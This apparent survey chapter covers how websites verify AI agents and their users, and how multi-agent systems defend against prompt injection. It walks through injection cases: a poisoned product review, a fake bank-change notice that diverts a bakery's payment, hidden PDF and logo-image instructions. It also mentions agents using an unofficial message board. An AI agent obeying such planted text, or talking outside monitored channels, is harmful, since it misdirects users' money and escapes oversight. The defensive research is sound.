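Cloudflare has accepted these signatures since 2025. Lee's *The age of agents* introduced a "signed agents" list for agents that act on their users' instructions. The first four were ChatGPT agent, Block's Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser. To join, an operator applies to Cloudflare, signs its requests and follows Cloudflare's policy.

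When an agent uses a remote browser, the company that runs the browser signs the requests. A site can therefore tell from Browserbase's signature that a request came through Browserbase, but not which of the many companies using it sent the request. Operators can be more precise by using separate keys. For example, Cloudflare's URL Scanner runs on Cloudflare's remote browser product but has its own signature, so sites can admit the scanner without admitting everyone else who uses the browser.

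Payment networks add a check on who the operator is. Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce* explains that Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay both use Web Bot Auth for shopping agents that register with the network. An agent's Web Bot Auth signature identifies it, and its registration assures the shop that the payment network, a business partner, knows the operator.

Most legitimate agents still have no verified identity, as the Arkose Labs figures described earlier show.

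### Cloudflare's case for recognizing the user

A signature that identifies a cloud browser or an agent service doesn't identify the user, who is the shop's customer. Cloudflare addressed this in a November 5, 2026 position paper by Bryan Becker, which Rijo (2026) summarizes in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*. Becker argues that websites bear nearly all the costs of problems with AI agents, including disputed purchases and articles that agents read without anyone seeing the ads.

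Becker treats a cloud agent as an intermediary, like a VPN. Sites have been able to block intermediaries and ask people to visit directly, but he argues that this will stop working once most traffic comes from agents. Rijo notes that the paper gives no figure for current agent traffic or date for when it might overtake human traffic. By the counts described earlier, agents are still a small share, so most sites could block them today without losing much traffic.

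Becker derives his Intermediation Principle from this. The business relationship between users and sites, and each party's security duties, should hold whether or not an agent acts between them. A site should be able to recognize a user who comes through an agent, serve them and hold them accountable as if they had come directly. The site should also be able to hold the agent and its operator accountable, because an agent can do things no person could, such as working around the clock on many tasks at once.

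This is reasonable for a customer with an account, who would have logged in anyway. It is less convincing for someone who only wants to read a page. People sometimes use an intermediary so that the site learns less about them, and a site has no obvious right to override that choice. Cloudflare's customers are mostly websites, which may help explain why the paper dwells on their losses.

The paper also sets out a four-level scale of user identity. A scale is useful because a news site may not need to know anything about a reader, while a bank has to know whose account it is opening. Cloudflare plans to take its proposals to standards bodies through a new Trusted Agent Delegation coalition, whose members it hasn't named. The paper mainly covers agents that run in the cloud and treats those on a user's own computer separately.

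### The Hashed User ID

The usual response to an attack is to block its source. Cloudflare acknowledges that when the source is an agent platform, this can also cut off every honest user of that platform. One of Cloudflare's tools already lets a site act against a single user of a shared agent instead.

Cloudflare creates a Hashed User ID by hashing a customer's username separately for each domain. In general terms, such a scheme computes:

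ID = H(site's secret, username)

H is a function that is easy to compute but very hard to reverse. A customer always gets the same ID at a given shop, so the shop can recognize her whichever agent she uses. Another shop has a different secret and gets a different ID for her, so the two shops can't match their customers by comparing IDs. Without the secret, anyone could hash a list of likely usernames and look for matches.

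According to Cloudflare's *Account abuse protection*, sites can use the ID in their security rules and traffic reports. If one of an agent's 10,000 users keeps placing fraudulent orders, a shop can block that account and still serve the other 9,999. The feature is in early access for large customers.

The ID depends on a username, so it doesn't help with visitors who never log in. It also wouldn't have helped much against the impostor at the marketplace. In a password attack, each attempt uses a different victim's username, so blocking those IDs would lock out the victims. A thief who does log in gets the owner's ID. To find out whether the owner wants a particular agent to act for her, the shop needs something from the owner.

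### Permission to use an account

Most buttons that connect one app to a person's account on another use OAuth, a standard from 2012. When an agent requests access to a user's account at an online shop, the shop asks the user to log in and shows her what the agent would be allowed to do. If she agrees, the shop gives the agent an access token, a string to attach to later requests. The token expires after a while, and the user can cancel the agent's access before then.

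A token for a shopping agent might contain:

```
{
  "iss": "shop.example",
  "sub": "customer-8841",
  "act": { "sub": "agent.example" },
  "scope": "orders:create",
  "exp": 1796432400
}
```

The "iss" field names the issuer, "sub" identifies the user's account, and "act" identifies the agent acting for that user. The "scope" field gives the permission, and "exp" gives the expiry time. The issuer signs the token, so the agent can't change the scope from "orders:create" to something broader.

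The token also removes the need for some of the behavioral checks described earlier. The shop expects the agent to call from a data center, and the agent never logs in as the user, so the shop has no reason to check whether she could have traveled from Denver to Virginia in five minutes.

OAuth permissions are often too broad for purchases. Permission to "create orders", for example, covers both a $20 pair of socks and a $2,000 television. A 2023 extension lets an agent request narrower permissions, such as a maximum amount, but each shop has to support it. Most access tokens also work for whoever holds them, so a thief who copies one can use it until it expires or the user cancels it.

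Even the agent's name in the token can be ambiguous. Flanagan reports a discussion at the IETF's San Francisco meeting about whether an OAuth client ID identifies a piece of software or one running copy of it. "agent.example" might mean a product that thousands of people use, one user's copy of it, or a subagent started by that copy. A shop that wants to stop one runaway copy needs to know which of these the ID identifies.

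If an agent compares prices on 30 sites that require an account, the user has to approve it 30 times. Engineers at the IETF are developing ID-JAG, in which a login provider that the user already trusts signs a statement naming the user, the agent and the service. The agent exchanges this statement for an access token without another login page. The service must also trust the login provider, so the method is easiest to use within a company that already manages its employees' logins. Cloudflare plans to support ID-JAG, but in *auth.md*, its file for visiting agents, it asks them not to try the method yet.

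### Permission for one purchase

A mandate is a signed statement of what the user wants to buy. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, as published in September 2025, has two main kinds. If the user is present, she signs a Cart Mandate for the exact items and price. If she wants the agent to buy something later without her, she signs an Intent Mandate that states her conditions. A third document, the Payment Mandate, shows the bank and the card network that an agent took part.

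An OAuth token typically comes from the shop and gives an agent access to an account, while a mandate comes from the user and describes a transaction. The user's device signs the mandate with a key that the agent doesn't have, so the agent can't raise its own spending limit, even if a prompt injection causes it to try.

Software can check most of an Intent Mandate without interpreting language. If the user allows a total budget B until time T, and the agent has already spent S, a purchase at price p and time t must satisfy:

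S + p ≤ B and t ≤ T

With a budget of $150, a $139 purchase leaves $11. Somebody has to keep track of how much has been spent, or the agent could present the same mandate at five shops and spend $695. The user's bank or card network is the natural choice because it sees all the payments.

The description of the goods is harder to check. "Waterproof boots, size 39" covers hundreds of products, some of them badly made. A narrower description gives the agent less room for error but may rule out the pair the user would have liked best.

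### Proof that a person stands behind the agent

Sometimes a site only needs to know that a real person is behind an agent, for example to give each person one free trial or one vote in a poll. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues proposed personhood credentials for this purpose in 2024. An issuer, such as a government office, gives a credential to someone after checking that she is a real person who hasn't already received one. She can then prove to a site that she has a credential without revealing which one.

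To enforce "one per person", the site needs to recognize a returning holder. The credential contains a secret s, from which the holder's software computes a different pseudonym for each site:

pseudonym = f(s, site)

A person who starts 40 agents gives them all the same pseudonym at one shop, so they share one free trial. At another shop, they have a different pseudonym that nobody can link to the first. These pseudonyms resemble the Hashed User ID, but the person's own software computes them, so no company has to know her username.

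Of the systems large companies are building, the PACT protocol described earlier is the closest to one credential per person. Security World Market's *Cloudflare partners with browser firms on privacy protocol for internet* presents it as a way to identify genuine visitors. PACT gives a weaker guarantee than one credential per person because several companies could each vouch for the same person.

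Neither kind of proof shows what the user allowed or whether she is honest. People can also lend or sell their credentials. An attacker who needs 500 identities would have to find 500 people, which would cost $10,000, assuming $20 each. That is four times the cost in the earlier subscription example, but still affordable for a profitable fraud. The credential would stop the attacker from turning those 500 identities into 5,000 at no extra cost.

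| Proof | Who operates the agent | Who the user is | What the user allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth signature | Only a web address | – | – |
| Registration with a payment network | Yes, if the network checked | – | – |
| Hashed User ID | – | An account at that site | – |
| OAuth access token | Usually a product name | An account at that site | A type of action |
| Signed mandate | – | The holder of a key | Particular goods or conditions |
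| Personhood credential | – | Some person, unnamed | – |

### One purchase from start to finish

Suppose Ana asks her agent, run by a company called Errand, to buy new waterproof boots in size 39 for at most $150 by Friday. Her phone shows her these conditions, and she signs them as an Intent Mandate.

The agent contacts a shop that has its own sales agent. The first request carries a Web Bot Auth signature, which the shop verifies with the key on Errand's website. The shop now knows that the request comes from Errand and can apply the rate limit it has set for Errand. It also finds Errand in a payment network's register, so it knows which company to contact if something goes wrong.

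The shop gives each new customer a $10 discount. Ana's agent presents her personhood credential, and the shop sees that this pseudonym hasn't been used to claim the discount yet. The shop can give her the discount without knowing her name.

Ana has an account with the shop that stores her address and earlier orders. Her agent presents an OAuth token that lets it read the account and place orders but not change the delivery address. The shop's agent sees that she returned a narrow pair last year and suggests a wider model at $149, or $139 after the discount.

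The proofs so far protect the shop or Ana's account. Ana's agent also needs to verify that the offer is genuine. The encrypted connection shows that the agent is talking to the shop's website, but it leaves no record that the agent could show a bank later. The shop therefore signs the cart, which lists the boot model, the price and the return policy. If the shop charges Ana $159, she can use the signed cart to prove that it offered the boots for $139.

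Her agent passes the signed cart and the mandate to her payment provider, which checks that $139 is within the budget and that Friday hasn't passed. The provider pays, and Ana gets a receipt.

Each proof would stop a different attack. An impostor without Errand's key would fail the first check. Someone who stole only the OAuth token could place an order but couldn't pay for it with Ana's money or redirect the parcel. A hijacked agent couldn't spend more than $150.

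Ana could still end up with the wrong boots. Suppose a seller hides an instruction in a product review telling agents to choose a poor pair at $148. Ana's agent follows it, and every check passes because the agent is genuine, the token is valid and the price is within her budget. If Ana had to approve the exact cart, she might notice the mistake, unless she approves requests without reading them. For a $139 purchase, many people would probably accept the risk and rely on the return policy.

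### Agents that don't sign

Meunier and Major designed the protocol for honest agents that want sites to recognize them. Signing is voluntary, and they accept that the protocol can't catch attackers who don't identify themselves or who abandon an address once sites block it.

If an operator publicly promises to sign all its requests, a site can still block impostors by rejecting any unsigned request that uses the operator's name. This would have stopped the attack on the marketplace under that name, but the attackers could have switched to the name of an ordinary browser, and the site would again have had to judge them by their behavior.

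Requiring a signature from every agent makes more sense for a service built only for agents than for a website that everyone uses. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a guide for public services and businesses, recommends "No signature, no entry" as the first of three checks on agents. The other two cover what the person allowed and the service's own limits. If Arkose's figure applied to a typical shop, the first check would block 977 of every 1,000 legitimate agent sessions that the shop recognized. Meunier and Major also warn that a missing signature isn't evidence that a sender is automated or trying to hide, since most web requests have none.

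Operators may have little reason to sign their agents' requests until sites reward it. Lee writes that Cloudflare always gives its own signed browser a bot score of 1, the score for the most automated traffic. A site that blocks low scores will block that browser unless the site's owner makes an exception, while an unsigned agent that imitates a person may get through.

Loosemore replies that services should limit actions as well as check identities. A service can cap spending, ask the account holder to confirm unusual requests, and provide a receipt and a way to undo mistakes. These protections work even if the service can't tell whether a person or an agent is clicking.

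### Approval lists as gatekeepers

A site learns very little from a valid signature if it doesn't know the address, so it will probably check the address against someone else's list. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* supports signatures as a basis for accountable traffic but objects to how Cloudflare uses them. To get the approval that sites trust, an operator has to apply to Cloudflare, meet its policy and send enough traffic. Cloudflare removes agents that become inactive. A new operator could be stuck, because it needs traffic to get approval but can't build up traffic while sites block it.

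Supporters usually reply that the protocol itself is open. Any operator can publish a key without asking permission, and any site can check it without using Cloudflare. A site can also keep its own records and gradually raise an unknown agent's limits if it behaves well. There could be several competing lists, as there are for spam, and a site could use more than one.

This reply is right about the technology, but convenience matters more than it suggests. A small shop is unlikely to evaluate hundreds of agents itself and will probably accept whatever its security provider recommends. Because so many sites use Cloudflare, one default setting there can affect a large part of the web. Payment networks have similar influence over online shopping, because a shop that accepts Visa has a strong reason to accept Visa's list of agents.

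PACT, which tries to avoid naming anyone, faces the same suspicion. Montti (2026) uses the word "gatekeeping" in the headline *Google And Shopify Back Cloudflare’s AI Bot Gatekeeping Initiative*. Whatever the technical design, someone still has to decide which companies may vouch for users. Publishing the criteria and letting rejected operators appeal would reduce the problem but not remove it, as would giving unlisted agents slower service instead of none.

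### Identifiers that let sites track people

Proof of identity can also be used to track people. Meunier and Major advise against tying a signing key to an individual, because every site that received a signature could then recognize that person. When thousands of users share an operator's key, it reveals little about any of them. But someone who runs a personal agent at her own web address, as Alice does in their example, would reveal that address to every site her agent visits. People who run their own agents to avoid large companies would therefore be the easiest to track.

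Cloudflare's identity service, announced in August 2026 along with its wallets, takes the opposite approach. Fortune reports that it gives each user a permanent web address, which she can assign to several agents to identify her to merchants. This is convenient for someone who wants shops to remember her, but if she uses the same address everywhere, shops can combine their records about her, even if she uses a pseudonym.

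Identifiers that differ at each site, such as the Hashed User ID or the pseudonyms from a personhood credential, prevent this simple kind of matching. They don't protect a customer who gives two shops the same email address and delivery address. Cloudflare could also calculate a customer's Hashed User ID at every site that uses the feature, so people have to rely on its policies. The anonymous credentials described earlier reduce the need for that trust but have their own drawbacks.

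Flanagan is also concerned that an agent's instructions can reveal much more than its visits, a problem that identifiers alone don't address. Someone who looks at airline websites gives away little. If she asks an agent for a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and gets her to a job interview without her employer finding out, she discloses her health, budget and plans, though nobody involved in the booking needs to know all three.

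Mandates are a concrete example of this problem because they put the user's conditions in writing. If Ana's agent showed her whole mandate to the shop, the shop's agent would learn that she is willing to pay $150 and might not offer the boots for $139. The agent should therefore show the limit only to the payment provider, which has to enforce it, and give the shop just the size and type of boot. The provider would still build up a detailed record of what Ana wanted and how much she was prepared to spend. Until now, card companies usually haven't known the most a customer would have paid for a purchase.

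## Tracking where a message came from and limiting what it can do

Suppose a bakery owner asks her agents to pay this month's flour invoice, up to $500. One agent, the reader, opens the supplier's web page, where an attacker has posted a false notice that the supplier has changed banks and wants payments sent to a new account. The reader honestly reports that the bakery owes $420 and passes on the new account number. A second agent, the planner, turns the report into a payment order, and a third, the payer, sends the money to the attacker.

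Checking the senders wouldn't have stopped this. The reader really is the bakery's agent, so its signature is valid, and the owner did authorize a payment. The report is also short and fluent, so a perplexity filter would pass it. A 2026 commentary in SC Media describes a similar case, in which an agent summarizing a PDF follows hidden instructions to change a customer's email address and reset the password. Every credential is valid, but nobody asked for the change. Security researchers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its authority.

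The payer also needs to know where the account number came from, which requires tracking the source of the message's content as well as verifying the sender's identity.

### Signed records of a message's sources

A provenance chain is a series of signed records that link each message to the material behind it. The bakery would need three:

- Record A covers the web page. It contains the page's address and a hash of its text.
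- Record B covers the reader's report and lists record A as its source.
- Record C covers the payment order and lists record B and the owner's request as its sources.

The payer checks the signature on record C, follows the references back to record A, and finds that the order depends partly on a public web page. If anyone changes a record, its signature no longer matches.

The agents shouldn't write these records themselves, because the reader might leave out the web page by mistake or because of an injection. In *PCM* (Proof-Carrying Messages, 2026), each agent's tool calls go through a signing service that the agent can't control, and the receiver checks the whole chain again. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) sorts information into seven kinds of origin, such as a user's explicit statement or a verified tool result. Its software offers no way to sign untrusted tool text or a model's own prose,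 so neither can pass as verified.

Unverified provenance information can do harm. In *LDP* (2026), which describes a protocol for delegating work between agents, unreliable confidence scores made the agents' combined answers worse than they were without provenance information.

*Agentic AI Defense* (Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues, 2026) tested signed labels on an email assistant made up of several agents. The attacker hid instructions in the image of a company logo, and they became readable only after a tool decoded the image. The defense labeled all of the tool's output as untrusted, without trying to recognize malicious images, and blocked sensitive actions that depended on that output. None of the 24 attack texts succeeded against this defense, while 62.5% got past a keyword scanner.

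Unsigned labels worked as well as signed ones within a single trusted system but failed when a compromised agent relayed the data. Signing the labels isn't enough either, because a compromised agent could attach a valid label from an unrelated, trusted item. Yocam and colleagues' system therefore keeps its own record of what each agent has read. This protects only traffic that passes through the system, so it wouldn't cover an unofficial channel like the message board that OpenAI's agents found in July 2026.

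### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and uses them to decide which actions the data may influence. The idea dates from the 1970s. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, applied it to agents in a system called FIDES. Each piece of data has an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, public or private. If an agent produces z from x and y, then:

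label(z) = label(x) ⊔ label(y)

The symbol ⊔, called a join, selects the more restrictive of two labels. Combining trusted and untrusted data gives untrusted data, and combining public and private data gives private data. A confidentiality label can also list permitted readers. If Ana, Ben and Cara may read one document and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both.

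Before a tool runs, ordinary code checks the labels against a policy. Two rules cover most cases:

- An agent may take a consequential action, such as making a payment, only if the decision rests on trusted data.
- An agent may send data only to recipients who have permission to read it.

An attacker can't get around these rules with better wording, because the code never interprets the text. But the rules can easily stop legitimate work too, because once a planner has read an untrusted page, everything it writes afterward is untrusted.

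FIDES and CaMeL, another system from 2025, reduce this problem by storing untrusted text in variables. The planner receives only a name, such as "page_1", and can pass the variable to a tool without reading its contents. If the task requires information from the text, a separate "quarantined" model without tools reads it and stores its answer in another variable.

The two systems differ in how much the planner may learn. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) explain that CaMeL's plan can't depend on what tools return during the task. FIDES lets the planner open a variable, but treats the planner's later decisions as untrusted. FIDES can also restrict the quarantined model to a yes-or-no answer. An attacker might still change the answer but can't fit a new instruction into a single bit.

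*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that CaMeL works without access to the model's internals. But CaMeL writes its plans in a restricted form of Python, and the paper argues that some of the language's remaining features make strong guarantees difficult.

### The bakery's invoice, step by step

With these rules, the attack on the bakery would go as follows:

| Step | Label | Action the label blocks |
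|---|---|---|
| The owner asks the planner to pay the invoice | Trusted, public | None |
| The reader opens the supplier's page | Untrusted, public | Changing the bakery's list of suppliers |
| The reader signs and sends its report | Untrusted, public | Changing the list of suppliers |
| The planner reads the report and looks up the bakery's bank balance | Untrusted, private | Sending the balance to the supplier |
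| The planner tells the payer to send $420 to the new account | Untrusted, private | Making the payment |

The report isn't trusted just because the reader signed it, and the payer doesn't have to judge whether the order looks suspicious. But the payer would also refuse the order if the page were genuine, because the labels would be the same.

To pay honest invoices, the planner can take the account number from the bakery's trusted supplier list. A quarantined model extracts only the amount from the page, and the payment tool accepts untrusted amounts up to $500. The attacker can no longer redirect the money, but could still raise the bill from $420 to $500. If the supplier really has changed banks, the owner has to update the list herself, preferably after calling the supplier.

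The labels also have to be right. Microsoft released FIDES in May 2026 as an experimental part of Agent Framework, its software for building agents. According to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), FIDES treats data from a tool that the developer forgot to label as trusted and public. If the bakery's developer forgot to label the web reader's output, the payment to the attacker would go through.

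### Permissions for each role

An operator can also limit the damage by giving each agent only the tools its role requires. The bakery's reader could open web pages and its payer could make payments, but neither could do both. The software behind the tools has to enforce these limits, because an injection could make an agent ignore a limit in its prompt. Microsoft advises developers to assume that an attacker with a prompt injection can make an agent do anything a user could.

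Scoped permissions alone wouldn't stop the bakery attack. The reader can't pay anyone, but its report leads the planner to instruct the payer, which can. PointGuard AI's *Google ADK Lets Low-Trust Agents Influence Privileged Automation* describes the same weakness in Google's software for building agents. That flaw now has a fix, and nobody has confirmed a real attack. The payer also needs limits within its role, such as a maximum amount and a list of approved accounts.

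*Breaking and Fixing Defenses Against Control-Flow Hijacking in Multi-Agent Systems* (Jha, Triedman et al., ICLR 2026) shows that attackers can evade defenses in which a language model checks messages between agents. It proposes ControlValve, which produces a graph of the permitted calls between agents and blocks all others. In the bakery example, the graph might let the planner call the reader and the payer but not let the reader call the payer.

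The fraudulent payment would follow a permitted route, so the graph alone would let it through. ControlValve also generates rules for each call based on its context, but whether they would stop the attack depends on how precise they are. A rule allowing the payer to pay only listed accounts would stop it, while a rule allowing it to pay only flour suppliers might not.

### Four defenses in a six-agent system

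*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026), presented at an ICML workshop, measured several of these defenses on six agents that analyze financial documents. Paul and Nandy ran 14 types of attack, with 50 attack texts each, on three models from 2024 and reported the highest success rate among the three. The agents' prompts already included an instruction to refuse unauthorized requests.

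The table shows how often attacks succeeded at each entry point. The last column covers attacks that manipulate how the coordinating agent assigns and combines work.

| Defense | User input | Tool outputs | Messages between agents | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signed provenance | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Cleaning messages | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
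| Scoped tools | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Anomaly monitoring | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Signed provenance cut successful injections between agents by 91%, from 31% to 2.8%, but had no effect on injections through tool outputs, which is how the bakery's attack begins. Paul and Nandy attribute the improvement to attackers being unable to forge signatures. But a reader agent misled by a poisoned page signs its own report, so the attack needs no forgery. The 91% reduction therefore probably doesn't apply when an honest agent relays poisoned content, unless the receiver also restricts what it does with outside material.

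Cleaning was the best single defense against poisoned tool outputs, reducing their success by 78%. It checks each message's format and length and uses a classifier to look for instructions. The classifier wrongly flags 2.3% of harmless content, which would interrupt about 29% of 15-message jobs if the errors are independent.

Paul and Nandy report that anomaly monitoring caught 84% of attacks on coordination. This figure matches the relative drop in the attack success rate, which fell from 28% to 4.5%. Most attempts failed even without monitoring, so the monitor may not have detected 84 of every 100 attempts.

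Scoped tools stopped every observed attempt by an agent to use a tool outside its role. This follows almost directly from the design, since the software refuses such calls. Attacks can still misuse an agent's permitted tools, which helps explain why 34% of the injections through tool outputs succeeded.

The four defenses together reduced the overall attack success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%, according to the paper, although the table's last row averages about 3.2% when weighted by the number of attack types. Either figure would be a large improvement, but the attack texts were fixed before the defenses were tested against them. Paul and Nandy cite research in which attackers who adapted to leading defenses succeeded more than 85% of the time.

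### The cost of suspicious agents

Operators can also tell agents to be wary of one another. Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) measured the drawbacks of this in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, a paper at the AI conference AAAI. They simulated a chemistry lab with seven agents and sent one of them a message designed to make the lab's robot cause an explosion. The agents often passed the instructions on in their own words.

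The researchers compared safety instructions, which warned agents about suspicious messages, with "vaccines", which gave agents a false memory of having handled a malicious message safely. The passive version of each encouraged agents only to refuse, while the active version also encouraged them to stop the message from spreading.

For each defense, the researchers ran the simulation 36 times on each of five OpenAI models. They separately tested whether agents would still accept unusual but harmless requests.

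| Defense | Runs without an explosion | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instructions | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instructions | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

Safety instructions prevented nearly half of the explosions but made the agents much less cooperative. One version of GPT-4o accepted 91.7% of the harmless requests without a defense and 16.7% with active instructions. An operator who measured only security would have missed this drop in cooperation.

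The active vaccine did well on both measures, but it may not work as well today. The study used simple attacks, one scenario and models from 2023 and 2024. Peigné and colleagues acknowledge that accepting odd requests is only a rough measure of cooperation. A vaccine still relies on the agent to recognize an attack, and the bakery's reader would have seen only an ordinary notice about a new bank account.

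### Tasks lost to information-flow control

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on the AgentDojo benchmark. Without policy checks, 152 injections succeeded against a basic agent, and with the checks none did. But the researchers had labeled every data field used by the benchmark's attacks as untrusted. The result shows that the checks work when the labels are right, but it doesn't measure how often developers will label data correctly.

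Even without attacks, the agent completed fewer tasks with the protection. With GPT-4o, the share of banking tasks completed fell from 98.8% for the unprotected basic agent to 52.5% for FIDES with policy checks. In office tasks, such as handling email and calendars, it fell from 75% to 59%. Many of the banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. The policy blocked these because a harmless instruction in an untrusted file gets the same label as an injection. Some other failures happened because GPT-4o mixed up variable names, and a stronger model, o1, completed more tasks.

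Kolluri and colleagues, several of whom also worked on FIDES, argue that this comparison is unfair. Many real agents ask a person to approve each consequential action, while FIDES needs approval only for actions that fail a policy check. They therefore counted the tasks each agent could finish without approval. With o3-mini, a basic agent finished 24.3%, FIDES 50.1%, and their new agent, Prudentia, 59.1%. Prudentia uses the labels and policies when planning, so it can avoid opening an untrusted variable unnecessarily.

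This is a good argument for a company that already requires approvals. It is weaker for a user who lets an agent act freely, because some tasks that used to succeed would fail. The experiment also assumed that people would approve every harmless action and stop every malicious one.

*SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gives a weaker guarantee so that agents can complete more tasks. It tracks labels across several agents and holds back irreversible actions until it has checked the whole sequence of steps. This can catch an attack in which each step looks harmless, such as when one agent retrieves a password, another rewrites the text and a third emails it.

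On four benchmarks, SafeFlow reduced the average success rate of attacks from 69.3% to 12.7%. With SafeFlow, the system completed 88.9% to 92.4% of harmless tasks, about four to five percentage points less than without it. However, a language model assigns some of SafeFlow's labels, and an attacker can try to mislead that model. When the researchers disguised the attacks with known jailbreak techniques, 19.1% to 32.3% succeeded.

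### When nearly everything becomes untrusted

The main objection to information-flow control is that restrictive labels spread until agents can do very little, a problem called label creep. If each item an agent reads has a 10% chance of being untrusted, the agent has a 41% chance of being restricted after five items and 88% after 20. Other agents that read its messages become restricted too.

The labels spread this far because it is hard to tell which inputs influenced a model's answer. *AGATE* (2026) found that checks based on matching content struggle when an agent rewrites a value or legitimately reuses text. FIDES avoids guessing by treating everything in the context as an influence on the answer.

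That assumption produces false alarms. In tests reported by *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), FIDES flagged 94 of 140 harmless cases in which untrusted data hadn't influenced the action. It also caught only 5 of 30 cases in which influence passed between sessions or agents. The paper's own tool, NeuroTaint, flagged one of the harmless cases and caught 28 of the 30. Yocam and colleagues point out, however, that NeuroTaint examines completed runs, so it could help explain the bakery's loss but not prevent it.

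In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) studied whether arranging agents better can contain label creep. They simulated thousands of tasks without a language model and counted the tool calls that carried a sensitive label. The labels marked confidential data, but labels marking untrusted data would spread the same way.

Connecting agents directly reduced the number of restricted calls, because messages didn't pass through other agents and cause those agents to be restricted too. With five agents and four sensitive tool calls out of 20, the share of calls restricted was about five percentage points higher when everything went through a central coordinator than with direct links. But connecting every pair of agents takes 10 links for five agents and 190 for 20, and the operator has to monitor them all. Giving the sensitive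 tools to a few specialized agents also reduced restrictions. Even the best arrangement restricted many calls, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need a safe way to relax labels.

One way to decide whether untrusted data can be trusted is to ask the user. In an example from Kolluri and colleagues, an email contains a to-do list with ten items. The user can read the email once and mark it as trusted, instead of approving ten separate actions. Yocam and colleagues let an authorized process mark data as trusted and keep a record of each decision. This raised the share of legitimate tasks completed from 67% to 100% without letting any of the tested attacks through.

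Relaxing labels makes the system more useful but gives attackers a new target. If the user endorses the email without noticing an eleventh item that an attacker added, the agent will treat that item as trusted too. Frequent requests for endorsement make such mistakes more likely because people tire of reading them. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) calls for principled rules on when it is safe to relax a label. It also calls for faster tracking, because current methods can slow agents down considerably.

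### Agreeing on formats

The other main objection is that provenance works best when one operator controls all the agents. Separate organizations would have to agree on what the records contain and what the labels mean. MCP and A2A already standardize how agents send messages, but one company might label its suppliers' data "trusted" while another uses the word only for its own data. According to *PCM*, the difficult part is defining what the records mean and getting different software to interpret them the same way.

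The technical side is further along. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) tested jointly signed records across three Amazon cloud zones and in working MCP and A2A systems. The tests show that the records can travel between machines, but not that competing companies will agree on what to put in them.

A receiver can also protect itself without any agreement by treating everything from outside as untrusted. Microsoft is considering this as the default for unlabeled tools. This approach is safe but restrictive, because a careful partner's data gets the same label as an anonymous web page.

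Organizations that often deal with each other could start with a narrower agreement. The flour supplier could sign its invoices with a key that the bakery already has, and the bakery could accept account numbers only from signed invoices. An attacker who altered the web page wouldn't have the key. The bakery would still depend on the supplier to check the account number before signing, especially if the supplier's own agents prepare the invoices.
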